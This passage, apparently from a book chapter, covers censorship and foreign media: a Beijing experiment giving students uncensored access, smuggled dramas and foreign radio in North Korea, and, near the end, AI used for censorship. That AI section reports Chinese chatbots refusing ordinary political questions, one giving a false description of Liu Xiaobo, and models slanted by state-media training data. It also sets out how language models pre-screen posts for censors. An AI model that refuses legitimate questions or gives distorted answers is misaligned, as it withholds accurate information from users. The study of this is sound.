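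Chen and Yang (2018) tested these explanations with an experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019). In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities, most of them at one of the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship and divided the other 1,476 at random. About two-thirds got a premium tool free for 18 months, and the rest did not. They encouraged about two-thirds of each group to read foreign news. The tool's server recorded which foreign sites the students visited, but not the students' names.

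Of every 100 students who received the tool without encouragement, only 55 activated it, about 40 used it regularly, and at most two often read foreign news with it. The other regular users went to sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook. By contrast, 86 percent of students who won a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, activated it within a week.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the students received newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained that foreign outlets often covered events differently. The newsletters had almost no effect on their reading. Then Chen and Yang sent them four short quizzes and paid $2.50 for each right answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool began to spend an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and they kept reading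 it after the payments stopped.

| | Free access only | Free access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 55% | 69% |
| Weekly time on the *New York Times* after the payments ended, all students given access | Almost none | About 3.4 minutes |
| Intended to pay for uncensored access after the experiment | 21% | 52% |

The students' few minutes a week on the newspaper's website were not trivial, since paying American subscribers spent only about 13. The students read more when there was more to learn. Their reading time was 157 percent above average in the week that news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak about secret offshore wealth that Chinese media did not cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), the encouraged students spent about 9 minutes on the site during the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, compared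 with about 2 minutes for students who had only the tool.

Fear seems a poor explanation for the lack of interest, because $2.50 is unlikely to persuade anyone to do something she thinks will get her into trouble. Chen and Yang also note that most students used the tool to look at pornography, although they knew it logged their visits. But students willing to risk embarrassment may still fear the police, and they may have felt safer reading a foreign newspaper because researchers had asked them to.

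Chen and Yang's explanation is that students underestimated the value of foreign news. More than 99 percent knew about censorship, but many thought foreign reports would add little to domestic coverage. Those who started reading changed their minds. Yang, who grew up in China, told the American Economic Association that a generation had grown up with a blocked internet, which could weaken demand. The experiment cannot rule out that students kept reading out of habit.

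Reading uncensored news changed what the encouraged students believed. By April 2017 they answered, on average, about 0.9 more of seven questions on censored recent events correctly than students without the tool, but did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. Their trust in the central government was about 21 percent lower. They expected the Chinese economy to grow 5.9 percent that year, 0.9 percentage points less than the other students expected. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, but at similar rates in every group.

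Chen and Yang chose elite students partly because such students have often led movements against authoritarian governments. But these students also have much to gain from the system, so other people might have reacted differently. The experiment also does not show how the government would respond if millions of people began reading foreign news. A new cybersecurity law in late 2016 suggested that it might act against VPNs.

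### How far the news travelled

Students at these universities lived four to a room, so Chen and Yang could test whether roommates learned from each other. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, each roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The effect was larger for the Panama Papers. Among students with neither the tool nor the encouragement, 56 percent answered correctly if no roommate had received both, and 78 percent did if one roommate had.

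The average effect is too small for news to keep spreading by itself. An informed student with three roommates passes a story to about 0.38 of them (3 × 0.127). If they pass it on at the same rate, each reader of foreign news adds fewer than one informed person in total, and the story dies out, like a typescript that too few readers retype. Students also have friends outside their rooms, whom Chen and Yang could not observe. But even with twice as many close contacts, each student would inform only about 0.76 others, and a story needs at least one to keep spreading.

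Chen and Yang used these rates to simulate what would happen if all the students had access. Free access alone would raise the share who could answer the Panama Papers question by only 3 percentage points. Access and encouragement together would raise it to 98 percent. They assumed that the censors would not respond.

Students who did not know about an event could not ask about it, and those who did know might not have wanted to raise a political topic. In a companion study, Chen and Yang found that students also misjudged how much others knew. Informed students tended to assume that others were equally informed, so they had little reason to tell them. Students without access thought that people who had never used such a tool would do as well on news quizzes as people who had.

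The encouraged students were no more likely to report taking part in protests, although someone who overestimates how many people know about a scandal should be more willing to act, since she expects others to join her. The students may have thought that their classmates knew about the Panama Papers but did not care, or cared but would not risk a career over it.

### When people start to look

Demand for uncensored information can rise quickly when censors block something people already use. After China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many Chinese users got circumvention tools and then visited other blocked sites for the first time, according to research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts that Chen and Yang cite. When the censors blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, students in the Beijing experiment who noticed the block spent more time reading it. A crisis can also increase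 demand, as *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (2022) reports.

Wider readership of foreign news does not necessarily increase discontent. *Information from Abroad* (Huang and Yeh, 2017), a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, found that people who admired the West and disliked their own government were more inclined to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Yet people who chose fairly positive foreign articles about other countries could think better of China after reading them. This resembles the East German result, although the experiment was short and used news articles, whereas East Germans watched entertainment for years.

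People's beliefs about one another may matter as much as the content. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, a 2026 conference paper on political videos, reports that participants said they were more tolerant of opposition to a law than they thought other people were. It suggests that the videos worked largely by changing such beliefs about others. Reading a foreign newspaper alone on her phone does little to correct a student's beliefs about what other people think.

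In both countries, discontented people often planned to leave. In Beijing, 21 percent of the other students planned on graduate school abroad, and the encouraged students were 13.5 percentage points more likely to do so. East Germans without Western television applied for more exit visas. Unlike a strike, emigration does not depend on others joining in, but it can become a visible response if enough people leave at once. In 1989 East Germans fled through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and viewers could follow the exodus on West German news while state television tried to suppress it. According to PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability*, an unsigned summary of research that compared that coverage with weekly approval surveys by East German television, the censorship backfired and public disapproval grew.

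## Smuggled media and foreign radio in North Korea

North Korea can send people to a labour camp for watching a South Korean soap opera, whereas East Germans could legally watch Western television and the students in Beijing risked little by reading a foreign newspaper. The North Korean state fixes radios and television sets to its own channels, and ordinary people cannot use the global internet. Smugglers have brought in foreign films and music since the 1980s, first on video tapes from Japan, then on discs, and more recently on USB drives and memory cards. Foreign stations have broadcast programmes for North Koreans since at least the early 1970s.

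### From China to a viewer

Smugglers commonly bring South Korean dramas in from China on USB drives, according to Amnesty International's *North Korea*, which summarises 25 interviews the organisation held in 2025 with escapees. Some customs officials presumably let foreign content through, since the law sets penalties of unpaid labour, demotion or dismissal for doing so. Escapees say that security officers routinely ask for bribes.

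Sellers then trade the drives in markets. Radio Free Asia (RFA) reported that in October 2022 the authorities planted informants in the market at Hyesan, a town on the Chinese border, who identified two teenagers selling drives with South Korean films. According to RFA, a firing squad shot both at an airfield while residents were forced to watch. The US government funds RFA, which, like Radio Free Europe, tries to provide the free press its listeners lack. *North Korea’s law on rejecting reactionary ideology and culture*, a guide by Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside the country, lists a dozen such cases and warns that outside journalists cannot verify them.

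A buyer usually shares the files with people she trusts. Many young viewers play them on a notetel, a portable video player that also receives television. Copying is far easier than it was with samizdat, which people had to type, because a computer can duplicate a whole series exactly in minutes. After the government closed the border in January 2020 and nearly all smuggling stopped, Daily NK reported that people stuck at home watched more South Korean content. They must have relied largely on copies already in the country.

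A borrower can still inform on a lender, and the police can trace a drive from one person to the next. In November 2021, according to RFA, the authorities in North Hamgyong province caught a man who had smuggled in copies of the South Korean series *Squid Game*. He was sentenced to death, a student who had bought a drive from the smuggled batch got life, and six other students who had watched the series got five years' hard labour.

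Activists in South Korea also used to send USB drives across the border by balloon, but President Lee Jae Myung's government banned this in 2025.

### What the surveys can show

Because nobody can poll North Koreans openly, the Seoul broadcaster Unification Media Group and Daily NK interviewed 50 people inside the country secretly by telephone and 100 recent escapees face to face. The Korea Times' *Survey* reports that 96 percent of those inside had seen foreign content, and that 88 percent knew someone punished under a December 2020 law against foreign culture. Only 2 percent of those inside watched almost every day, compared with 25 percent of the escapees, all of whom had left before the law took effect.

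The contrast suggests that the law has made people watch less often, though 2 percent of 50 is one person, and the escapees were a different group who answered in safety. People who take secret calls from Seoul are already breaking the rules, so they are probably bolder than their neighbours and more likely to watch. As a broadcaster, Unification Media Group also gains if its audience looks eager.

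Daily NK's *Suppressing Foreign Influence* (2024) describes a later survey of 100 people inside the country. It covered every region, though it favoured provincial capitals, and included almost equal numbers of men and women, whereas women usually outnumber men in surveys of escapees. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which a few trusted informants introduce other people. This may be the only practical method, but people tend to introduce friends who resemble them. If half of a town watches foreign films, but 90 percent of the people whom viewers introduce are also viewers, a survey that recruited everyone through viewers would put the town's viewership at 90 percent.

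Surveys of escapees have other biases. People who leave may have disliked the system more than those who stayed, and most left years ago. Arrivals in South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 224 in 2025. The last of Amnesty's interviewees escaped in June 2020, before the law existed, and most were between 15 and 25 when they left. Columbia Journalism Review's *A Secret Program Allowed VOA to Broadcast Television into North Korea* (2025) reports that several academics and journalists in Seoul think low-ranking defectors have an incentive to exaggerate. Journalists at RFA and the Voice of America (VOA) reject this criticism of their work.

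Radio Liberty's researchers could partly correct a biased sample because they had more than 50,000 interviews to sort into groups. The North Korean surveys are far too small for that, and their results depend heavily on who is surveyed. In 2010 the research firm InterMedia found that 77 percent of 250 escapees and North Korean businesspeople in China had owned a radio that could receive foreign stations. In 2022 Unification Media Group surveyed 100 people inside the country and found that about one in five owned one. Ownership may have fallen, but much of the gap probably comes from surveying different kinds of people.

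The surveys therefore show that foreign media reached people in many parts of the country and that viewers know the danger, but they don't show what percentage of the population it reached.

### The 2020 law

Before December 2020, only three articles of the criminal law dealt with foreign media, and the heaviest penalty they set was correctional labour. Amnesty's interviewees said the state was already executing people, but Amnesty could not determine which law, if any, the courts had used. Between 2009 and 2015, the authorities seemed to accept that they could not stop people watching and concentrated on distributors. The Law on Rejecting Reactionary Ideology and Culture, which the government adopted on 4 December 2020, set long sentences for viewers too.

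An amendment of August 2022 slightly reduced some of the penalties. Daily NK, which obtained the amended text, gives them as follows.

| | South Korean content | Content from hostile countries, such as the US and Japan | Pornography and "superstition" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching or keeping it | 5–10 years, more in serious cases | Up to 5 years, 5–10 in serious cases | 5–10 years, more in serious cases |
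| Importing or distributing it | Life | 10 years or more | Life |
| Large-scale distribution or organising group viewing | No separate penalty listed | Life or death | Death |

A person who watches an American film alone faces at most ten years, but someone who organises a group viewing can be executed. Daily NK's summary of the article on South Korean content includes no separate penalty for group viewings, but a person who showed a drama to friends could presumably receive the life sentence for distributing it. The heavier penalty for organisers may exist only because they, like distributors, reach more people. But people who watch together also see one another's reactions and know who else has seen the film. Other measures suggest that the authorities worry about this too. In 2026 they told officials inspecting universities to keep a close watch on students who moved around in groups.

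The law also makes it a crime not to report offenders. If a woman mentions a drama to a colleague, the colleague commits an offence by not informing on her. This makes people more careful about what they say, even to those who would never inform willingly. Friends who have watched together are safer, because none of them can report the others without admitting their own part. Parents can be fined if their careless upbringing leads their children to break the law.

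Several agencies enforce these rules. Officers of Group 109, a special unit against foreign media, search homes without warrants, often at dawn, and check bags and phones in the street. Fifteen of Amnesty's 25 interviewees mentioned the unit. A newer force, Unified Command 82, includes computer specialists who examine storage devices and activity logs. Leaders of neighbourhood groups of 25 to 50 families must report how many television sets each household has.

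People with money can still avoid punishment by paying bribes. Escapees told Amnesty that families paid $5,000 to $10,000, several years' income for most people, to keep a relative out of a camp. One man was caught three times as a schoolboy but went unpunished because his family had connections, while three of his sisters' friends, whose families could not pay, spent years in labour camps. Bribes worked less well during the crackdowns that Kim Jong Un ordered from the late 2010s. Sentences can also be lighter than the law requires. According to Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026), four unemployed men whom inspectors found watching films together in Sinuiju received labour training, a much milder penalty than five years in a camp.

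### Executions and what the crowd learns

Death sentences seem to have increased after the border closed. The Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organisation in Seoul, interviewed 880 escapees and counted 153 people condemned to death between January 2020 and mid-December 2024. DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026) reports that 38 had committed offences involving foreign culture, religion or superstition, compared with seven in an equally long period before the closure. The later count may well be too low, because few people have escaped since 2020. But the category includes owning a Bible, so not all 38 had handled films, and the law has led researchers to look harder for such cases. A 2025 report by the UN human rights office, based on more than 300 interviews, also found that the state had executed people for distributing foreign television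 series.

In January 2024 broadcasters showed footage, obtained by a South Korean institute, of two 16-year-olds being sentenced to 12 years' hard labour for watching and distributing South Korean content. The sentencing took place in a stadium in front of hundreds of students.

Officials often make whole towns or schools attend executions. One woman told Amnesty that tens of thousands of people gathered in Sinuiju in 2017 or 2018 to see the execution of someone accused of distributing foreign media. Public executions spread fear more widely than secret ones would, because everyone present learns the penalty and sees that the others have learned it too. Each person then has reason to expect her neighbours to be more afraid as well.

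The authorities used a case from January 2022 to warn people who lend and borrow foreign media. Daily NK's sources said that the authorities executed a senior secret police officer's daughter, who was in her twenties, and her boyfriend for watching and sharing South Korean programmes. They also said that about 20 people accused of borrowing her films or passing them on had to sit in the front row at the execution, and that officers then arrested them all.

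Publicly executing people for selling smuggled films also shows that the films are in demand, which may be a drawback for the government. But a spectator would find it hard to see the crowd's silence as support for the condemned.

### Phones that open only approved files

North Korean smartphones let the state interfere with hand-copying without having to find the memory cards people share. The phones check each file for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and will not open a file without one. A drama copied from a friend's memory card therefore will not play on an unaltered phone.

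The phones also reportedly take a screenshot every five minutes and store it in a folder that the owner cannot open. An inspector can see from these screenshots what the owner watched and when, even if she has deleted the file, whereas a samizdat typescript could at most lead the KGB to its last typist.

Participants in the survey by Unification Media Group and Daily NK described apps that bypass these controls, and a move from discs to SD cards, which are easier to hide. In 2026 the secret police arrested seven students at Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang who had developed a tool to get past the state's internet firewall and then watched and distributed South Korean videos. From August, inspectors searched students' laptops and phones at universities across the country and recovered deleted records. The authorities have also made people register their DVD players.

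The controls therefore restrict most people more than they restrict computer science students, who can alter their own devices. If only skilled users can open a file, everyone else depends on them, and the police need to watch fewer people. Notetels and ordinary computers remain an alternative, but officers can find them when they search a home.

### Shared viewing and shared grievances

Kim Gayoung, the name Amnesty gives to a woman who left in June 2020, said that workers, party officials and police all watched South Korean dramas, and that "everyone knows everyone watches, including those who do the crackdowns." If she is right, it was common knowledge among North Koreans that foreign dramas were popular. Viewers did not necessarily share a grievance, since people who enjoy a drama may still support the government, and a policeman who watches at home may still arrest his neighbour for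 watching. She was describing the years before the 2020 law, and people may now be less open.

None of the figures above shows whether viewers complain to one another about the government. The closest evidence concerns radio. *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information*, an article on the research website 38 North, cites a 2022 survey by RFA in which almost half of RFA's listeners had passed on what they heard to close family, friends and neighbours. Most of those listeners wanted international news, news about North Korea itself or practical help with daily life. People who pass on such news may also complain about what it reveals, but the survey does not show whether they do. RFA also ran the survey itself, among refugees, travellers and defectors, so the sample probably overrepresents its keener listeners.

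Some people do draw political conclusions. Paek Yosep, who defected in 2003, told the Associated Press that he was shocked to hear on South Korean radio about anti-government protests in Seoul, which he could not have imagined at home. Kim Ki-sung listened for ten years before he fled in 1999, choosing to leave as many discontented East Germans had, and says the broadcasts influenced his decision. The Independent's *Teams sending uncensored news into North Korea now face major crisis* (2025) includes both accounts. Both men now work for groups that send information north, so they are probably not typical listeners.

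Greg Scarlatoiu, director of the Washington-based Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, thinks the number of true believers in the regime is falling fast. Dramas may contribute to the decline by showing how much richer the South is. But West German entertainment seems to have made life more bearable for some East Germans, and nobody can compare North Korean towns in the same way. The severity of the punishment shows that Kim Jong Un considers the dramas a threat, but not whether he is right.

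In party documents leaked in 2021, Kim Jong Un called South Korean pop music a "vicious cancer" that was corrupting young people's clothes, hairstyles, speech and behaviour. These habits can also help people who follow South Korean media recognise one another. A student who uses a South Korean expression shows anyone who recognises it that she has probably watched South Korean dramas, while it may mean nothing to a listener who has not. The sign is weak, as the four knocks were in occupied Europe, because she may have picked up the expression from a friend.

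The state has also tried to eliminate South Korean ways of speaking. The 2020 law punishes speaking, writing or singing in the South Korean style with up to two years' labour in serious cases, and a January 2023 law increased the penalties for South Korean speech. Phones reportedly correct South Korean words as people type. Human Rights Watch reported that courts had sentenced 20 young athletes to between three and five years for using South Korean vocabulary.

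The clearest reported case of viewers who shared a grievance comes from Haeju, a city in the south-west. According to Daily NK's sources, as cited by Civicus Monitor, two university students ran a secret club that regularly watched South Korean videos and shared them with other students. The two also wrote notes criticising government policies, drawing on foreign material about capitalist countries. The authorities treated this as an attempt to subvert the state, executed both students in late May 2026 and forced student representatives to watch.

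The club met regularly, so members could learn what the others thought, which someone watching alone could not do. It is unclear whether the other members shared the two students' criticisms or came only for the films. The notes could have carried a grievance beyond the room, but they also first drew the secret police's attention and exposed the people who wrote them. One such report cannot show how common political discussion is, since clubs that escape detection leave no record and the police may have exaggerated this club's politics.

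### Stations closed by their own sponsors

People see a smuggled drama at different times, sometimes months apart, so nobody could use one to report yesterday's shooting or set the hour of a strike. Radio can carry the same news to the whole country at once, and listening leaves no file for an inspector to find. But listeners need an illegal radio, because a 2006 law requires manufacturers or owners to fix the tuning to state stations. If the police find a radio that tunes freely, the listener can be sent to a labour camp for up to three months.

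The regular audience for American stations was small. Surveys backed by the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees VOA and funds RFA, found that about 5 percent of defectors and North Korean travellers abroad had listened regularly to VOA and 7.5 percent to RFA. In January 2023 VOA also began broadcasting television into North Korea from South Korean towers near the border. The arrangement stayed secret until 2025. VOA showed a 25-minute discussion programme four times a week, and RFA added a short documentary in April 2024.

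At the beginning of 2025, 11 stations broadcast programmes for North Korea at 11 p.m. Within months the United States and South Korea had ended most of the airtime. In March President Donald Trump, who said that the American networks were biased or wasteful, signed an order to shrink the US Agency for Global Media, after which Voice of America and Radio Free Asia stopped broadcasting in Korean. In June South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung, switched off the loudspeakers that played news and pop songs across the border. In early July four radio stations believed to be run by South Korea's intelligence service also went off the air. One had broadcast without interruption since 1973, including during periods of good relations between the two Koreas.

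| Broadcasting to North Korea in 2025, according to 38 North | Start of the year | After the July closures |
|---|---|---|
| Stations at 11 p.m. | 11 | 5 |
| Frequencies at 11 p.m. | 25 | 6 |
| Hours a day, adding up all frequencies | 415 | 89 |

The loss of frequencies was worse than the loss of stations. As in the Soviet Union, the larger broadcasters had used many frequencies at once to get past the jammers. The four intelligence service stations alone had used 15, and at least one or two usually got through. If North Korea could jam 13 of those frequencies, it had more than enough transmitters to jam the six that remained at 11 p.m.

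North Korea soon turned its jammers on the surviving stations. On 30 July, the website 38 North heard noise over Voice of Freedom, which the defence ministry ran, and over KBS Hanminjok Radio, a service of South Korea's public broadcaster that had previously faced little jamming. Its article *North Korea retargets radio jamming* compares the noise to a jet engine. South Korean officials later said that the North had stopped jamming Southern broadcasts. Their first claim concerned only the frequencies that the intelligence service had abandoned, where there was nothing left to jam, but the North may also have reduced its jamming of the others later in the year.

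The defence ministry then suspended Voice of Freedom too. Losing its 24 hours of daily broadcasts would have cut the total from 89 hours to 65, about 84 percent below the level at the start of the year. This fits the 85 percent drop that 38 North reported that autumn.

South Korea's government wanted to reduce tension with the North, and its unification minister called radio and loudspeaker broadcasts "a relic of the Cold War". The intelligence service gave a different reason for ending the broadcasts, that the North had closed Pyongyang Broadcasting, its propaganda station for Southern listeners, in January 2024. Kim Jong Un had by then given up on unification and was about to have the unification monument in Pyongyang torn down, as 38 North's *Farewell, Pyongyang Broadcasting?* (2024) describes, so the closure was not a gesture of peace. South Korea had itself jammed Northern stations until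 they closed.

In return, the North switched off its own loudspeakers, which had kept people in the border city of Paju awake with howling and scraping noises for almost a year. It still refused talks, and in October 2026 it threatened to restart the speakers in a dispute over South Korean warning shots at the border. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to test propaganda loudspeakers along border* (2026), Paju residents heard a test on 29 October, with faint music followed by sounds like ghostly wails. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The North vowed to resume its loudspeaker broadcasts* (2026) reports that Seoul had not decided how to respond.

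North Korea had spent scarce electricity jamming these stations for decades without silencing them all. A ruler's police cannot reach a transmitter abroad, but the government that pays for it may shut it down to improve relations with the ruler or because it objects to the station's politics. Listeners cannot easily tell a closed station from a jammed one. Lee Si-young, a defector who runs Free North Korea Radio with five staff, said her colleagues were torn over whether to tell listeners that the other stations would return or that theirs was one of the few left.

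### Courts, Congress and a partial return

RFA shut down its news operations in October 2025. Its Korean service had nearly 50 staff before the cuts. The Straits Times' *Radio Free Asia to resume Korean broadcasts to reach North Korea* (2026) reports that the service restarted in January with four reporters in Seoul and plans for one original radio programme a week. Bay Fang, RFA's chief executive, said in February that RFA had been broadcasting to North Korea since December, so some transmissions may have begun before the new programmes were ready.

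Congress then gave USAGM $653 million, far more than the $153 million proposed for closing it down, according to The Independent's *Radio Free Asia resumes China broadcasts after Congress restores funding*. RFA still could not use the agency's transmitters. In a statement for its thirtieth anniversary on 29 September, Radio Free Asia (2026) said it was funding limited shortwave broadcasts itself and had kept its language teams working under contracts. It was rebuilding the Korean and Mandarin desks first and planned to hire permanent staff over two years.

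RFA also plans to put digital media first. This makes sense for Chinese audiences, who can use VPNs, but it would reach few people inside North Korea. It could serve North Korean labourers, students and diplomats abroad, many of whom can access the global internet on their phones. Lee Young-hyeon, a defector who became a lawyer in South Korea, launched a website and an app for them in 2025. Some of these people will go home with news to pass on, though no more than a few in each district.

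The American cuts also threatened Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. In April 2025 federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to restore funding to VOA and the other networks. RFE/RL stayed in operation. When it announced that its president would step down on 15 September 2026, his successor, Lisa Curtis, credited him with helping it survive a "period of uncertainty", according to RFE/RL's *Президент медиакорпорации РСЕ/РС Стивен Капус покинет свой пост* (2026).

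VOA has regained only part of its broadcasting despite winning in court. In March 2026 Lamberth ruled that Kari Lake, the Trump ally who ran USAGM during the cuts, had held her position unlawfully. Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* explains that this cancelled her layoffs and spending cuts on paper, though much of the damage could not be undone. Lamberth also ordered the agency to reverse its reduction of VOA's operations, which had included putting 1,042 employees on leave. In August VOA agreed to restart its Ukrainian service. By October it was broadcasting in eight languages, compared with 49 before the cuts, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by the campaign site Save VOA. That month the government argued that parts of the lawsuits no longer mattered because the agency had changed its policies.

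A federal appeals court ruled on 10 November that officials acted illegally when they tried to fire VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz. Congress had required an independent board to approve his removal, and Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press welcomes the decision as a protection for the station's independence in *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). The ruling does not put any programmes back on the air. On 30 November journalists and unions asked Lamberth to make USAGM disclose its plan for reviving VOA (Brill, *Reporters, Unions Want USAGM To Explain VOA Revival Plan*, 2026).

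Religious stations have continued throughout, including one that reaches North Korea from a 250-kilowatt transmitter on the South Korean island of Jeju, but they do not broadcast news. The small private news stations had relied largely on American grants that the Trump administration was trying to end, and they can probably expect little help from Seoul. In early December 2026, South Korea's parliament passed a budget that more than tripled planned loans for joint projects with the North and sharply cut funds for North Korean human rights (Kim 2026, *Seoul triples budget for inter-Korean projects, slashes funds for human rights*).

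## What AI adds to censorship, forgery and persuasion

Most foreign broadcasting to North Korea went off the air in 2025. That same year, Chinese regulators were pressing companies to make their artificial intelligence (AI) better at blocking political content. Much of this AI consists of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to classify text, answer questions and write. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on one. China's government uses AI to censor, and a network linked to the Russian government uses it to forge foreign news. Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from experiments.

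### Reading what people write

Censors who do all the reading themselves have to choose what to open. Polish officers could presumably pick out letters to Radio Free Europe by their addresses, but no ministry had the staff to search every private letter for complaints. North Korean phones save screenshots of what their owners do, but an inspector still has to take the phone and look through them.

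A language model can do a censor's first reading of posts. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) describes about 300 gigabytes of leaked data from a Chinese censorship system that uses such a model. The news site TechCrunch examined 133,000 flagged examples, on topics including corruption, military matters, Taiwan, labour disputes and political satire. Keyword filters usually miss satire, so a model that can recognise it would close a gap that writers under censorship have relied on. The leak is good evidence that somebody was building the system, but it doesn't show how many posts the system went on to remove.

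From April to July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ran a campaign against what it called the abuse of AI. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the regulator reported that companies such as 360 and DeepInsight Technology had made their models more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This work costs the state little because it makes companies responsible for what appears on their platforms. The companies have reason to exaggerate their diligence to a regulator that can shut them down.

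AI eases the labour limit on censorship, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people in one region send a million messages a day, and 1,000 of them complain about the government. A censor who takes ten seconds per message reads 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so 20 censors read 57,600. If they choose messages at random, they find about 58 of the complaints. Now suppose a program sorts the messages first, and correctly classifies 91 percent of the complaints and 91 percent of the harmless messages. It flags 910 complaints and about 89,900 harmless messages. If the same 20 censors read only flagged messages, they find about 577 complaints, about ten times as many.

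The 91 percent accuracy comes from Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), in which a program told Chinese text that had been through censorship from text that had not. They built it to study bias in chatbots, so a censor's own program might do better or worse. At this accuracy the ruler still needs censors, because only about one flagged message in a hundred is a complaint. If he punished everyone the program flagged, he would frighten people but learn little about who opposed him.

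A program might also separate people who complain from people who organise, and Chinese censors care more about the second group. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that four Chinese-developed models could tell whether a request would help bring people together or only expressed an opinion. The test doesn't show that any censor uses the models this way.

### Chatbots that refuse

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that undermines national unity or social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

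Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, generally 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed posts about on social media.

| Model, asked in Chinese | Country | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
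| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China, released before the 2023 rules | 10% |
| Llama 2 and GPT models | United States | 0–3% |

Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this description. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong are nearby.

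Chinese models might refuse questions because of the law or because they learned from text that had already been censored. If the training text were the whole explanation, asking in English should remove most of the difference between Chinese and American models. Chinese models did refuse less often in English, but still far more often than American ones. They also refused much less on 30 milder topics. ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits the legal explanation too, although its developers came from a university and may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that the law was the cause.

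A comparison of newer models is less clear-cut. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested four Chinese and four American models on harmful political requests, such as help with suppressing opponents, and on harmful requests unrelated to politics. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese gave a difference at least that large, so chance could explain the result. The two studies also made different kinds of request, and a model that refuses to help plan a coup can still say who Liu Xiaobo was.

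The same researchers then changed only the place names in their requests. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse help with peaceful political activity in Beijing or Shanghai than in Washington or an invented town. They refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. A rule against criticism alone would not explain those refusals. The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, so they were less selective than the censors political scientists have studied.

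Outsiders can count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. She cannot tell from it whether thousands of others have asked the same question. The answers can also change without notice. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Alex Colville of the China Media Project, who found that DeepSeek's answers about the South China Sea had tightened within about four months.

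In tests reported in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, since the researchers sometimes counted a model's statement that it did not know a person as a refusal.

### State media in the training data

A chatbot can lean towards a foreign government that has no legal power over its maker, because it has learned from that government's newspapers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for a party study app. That is about 41 times the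 number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had been copied to other sites.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model, extra training on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text also made it more favourable, but less so. The version with the most training on scripted articles called China a democracy, while the original model and the version with the same amount of training on web text called it an autocracy.

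Researchers asked GPT-3.5, a commercial product, the same political questions in Chinese and English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government in 75.3 percent of pairs. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. The 75.3 percent measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. The figure was higher for larger models, at 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, but another AI judged those answers.

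Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, chatbots tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations, and that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data commercial models are trained on. The research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models (Fortune, 2026).

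The problem may be worst in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which draws on 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of the Uyghur text in web data for language models. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in western China, where few independent Uyghur writers can publish.

Developers can reduce the problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training data and treating Russian text on some subjects with special care, because Russian law suppresses one side of the argument. People who can reach a foreign chatbot can also ask in English. GPT-4o refused none of the questions about Chinese politics. But China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so most people there would need to get around the firewall first.

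### Forged foreign news

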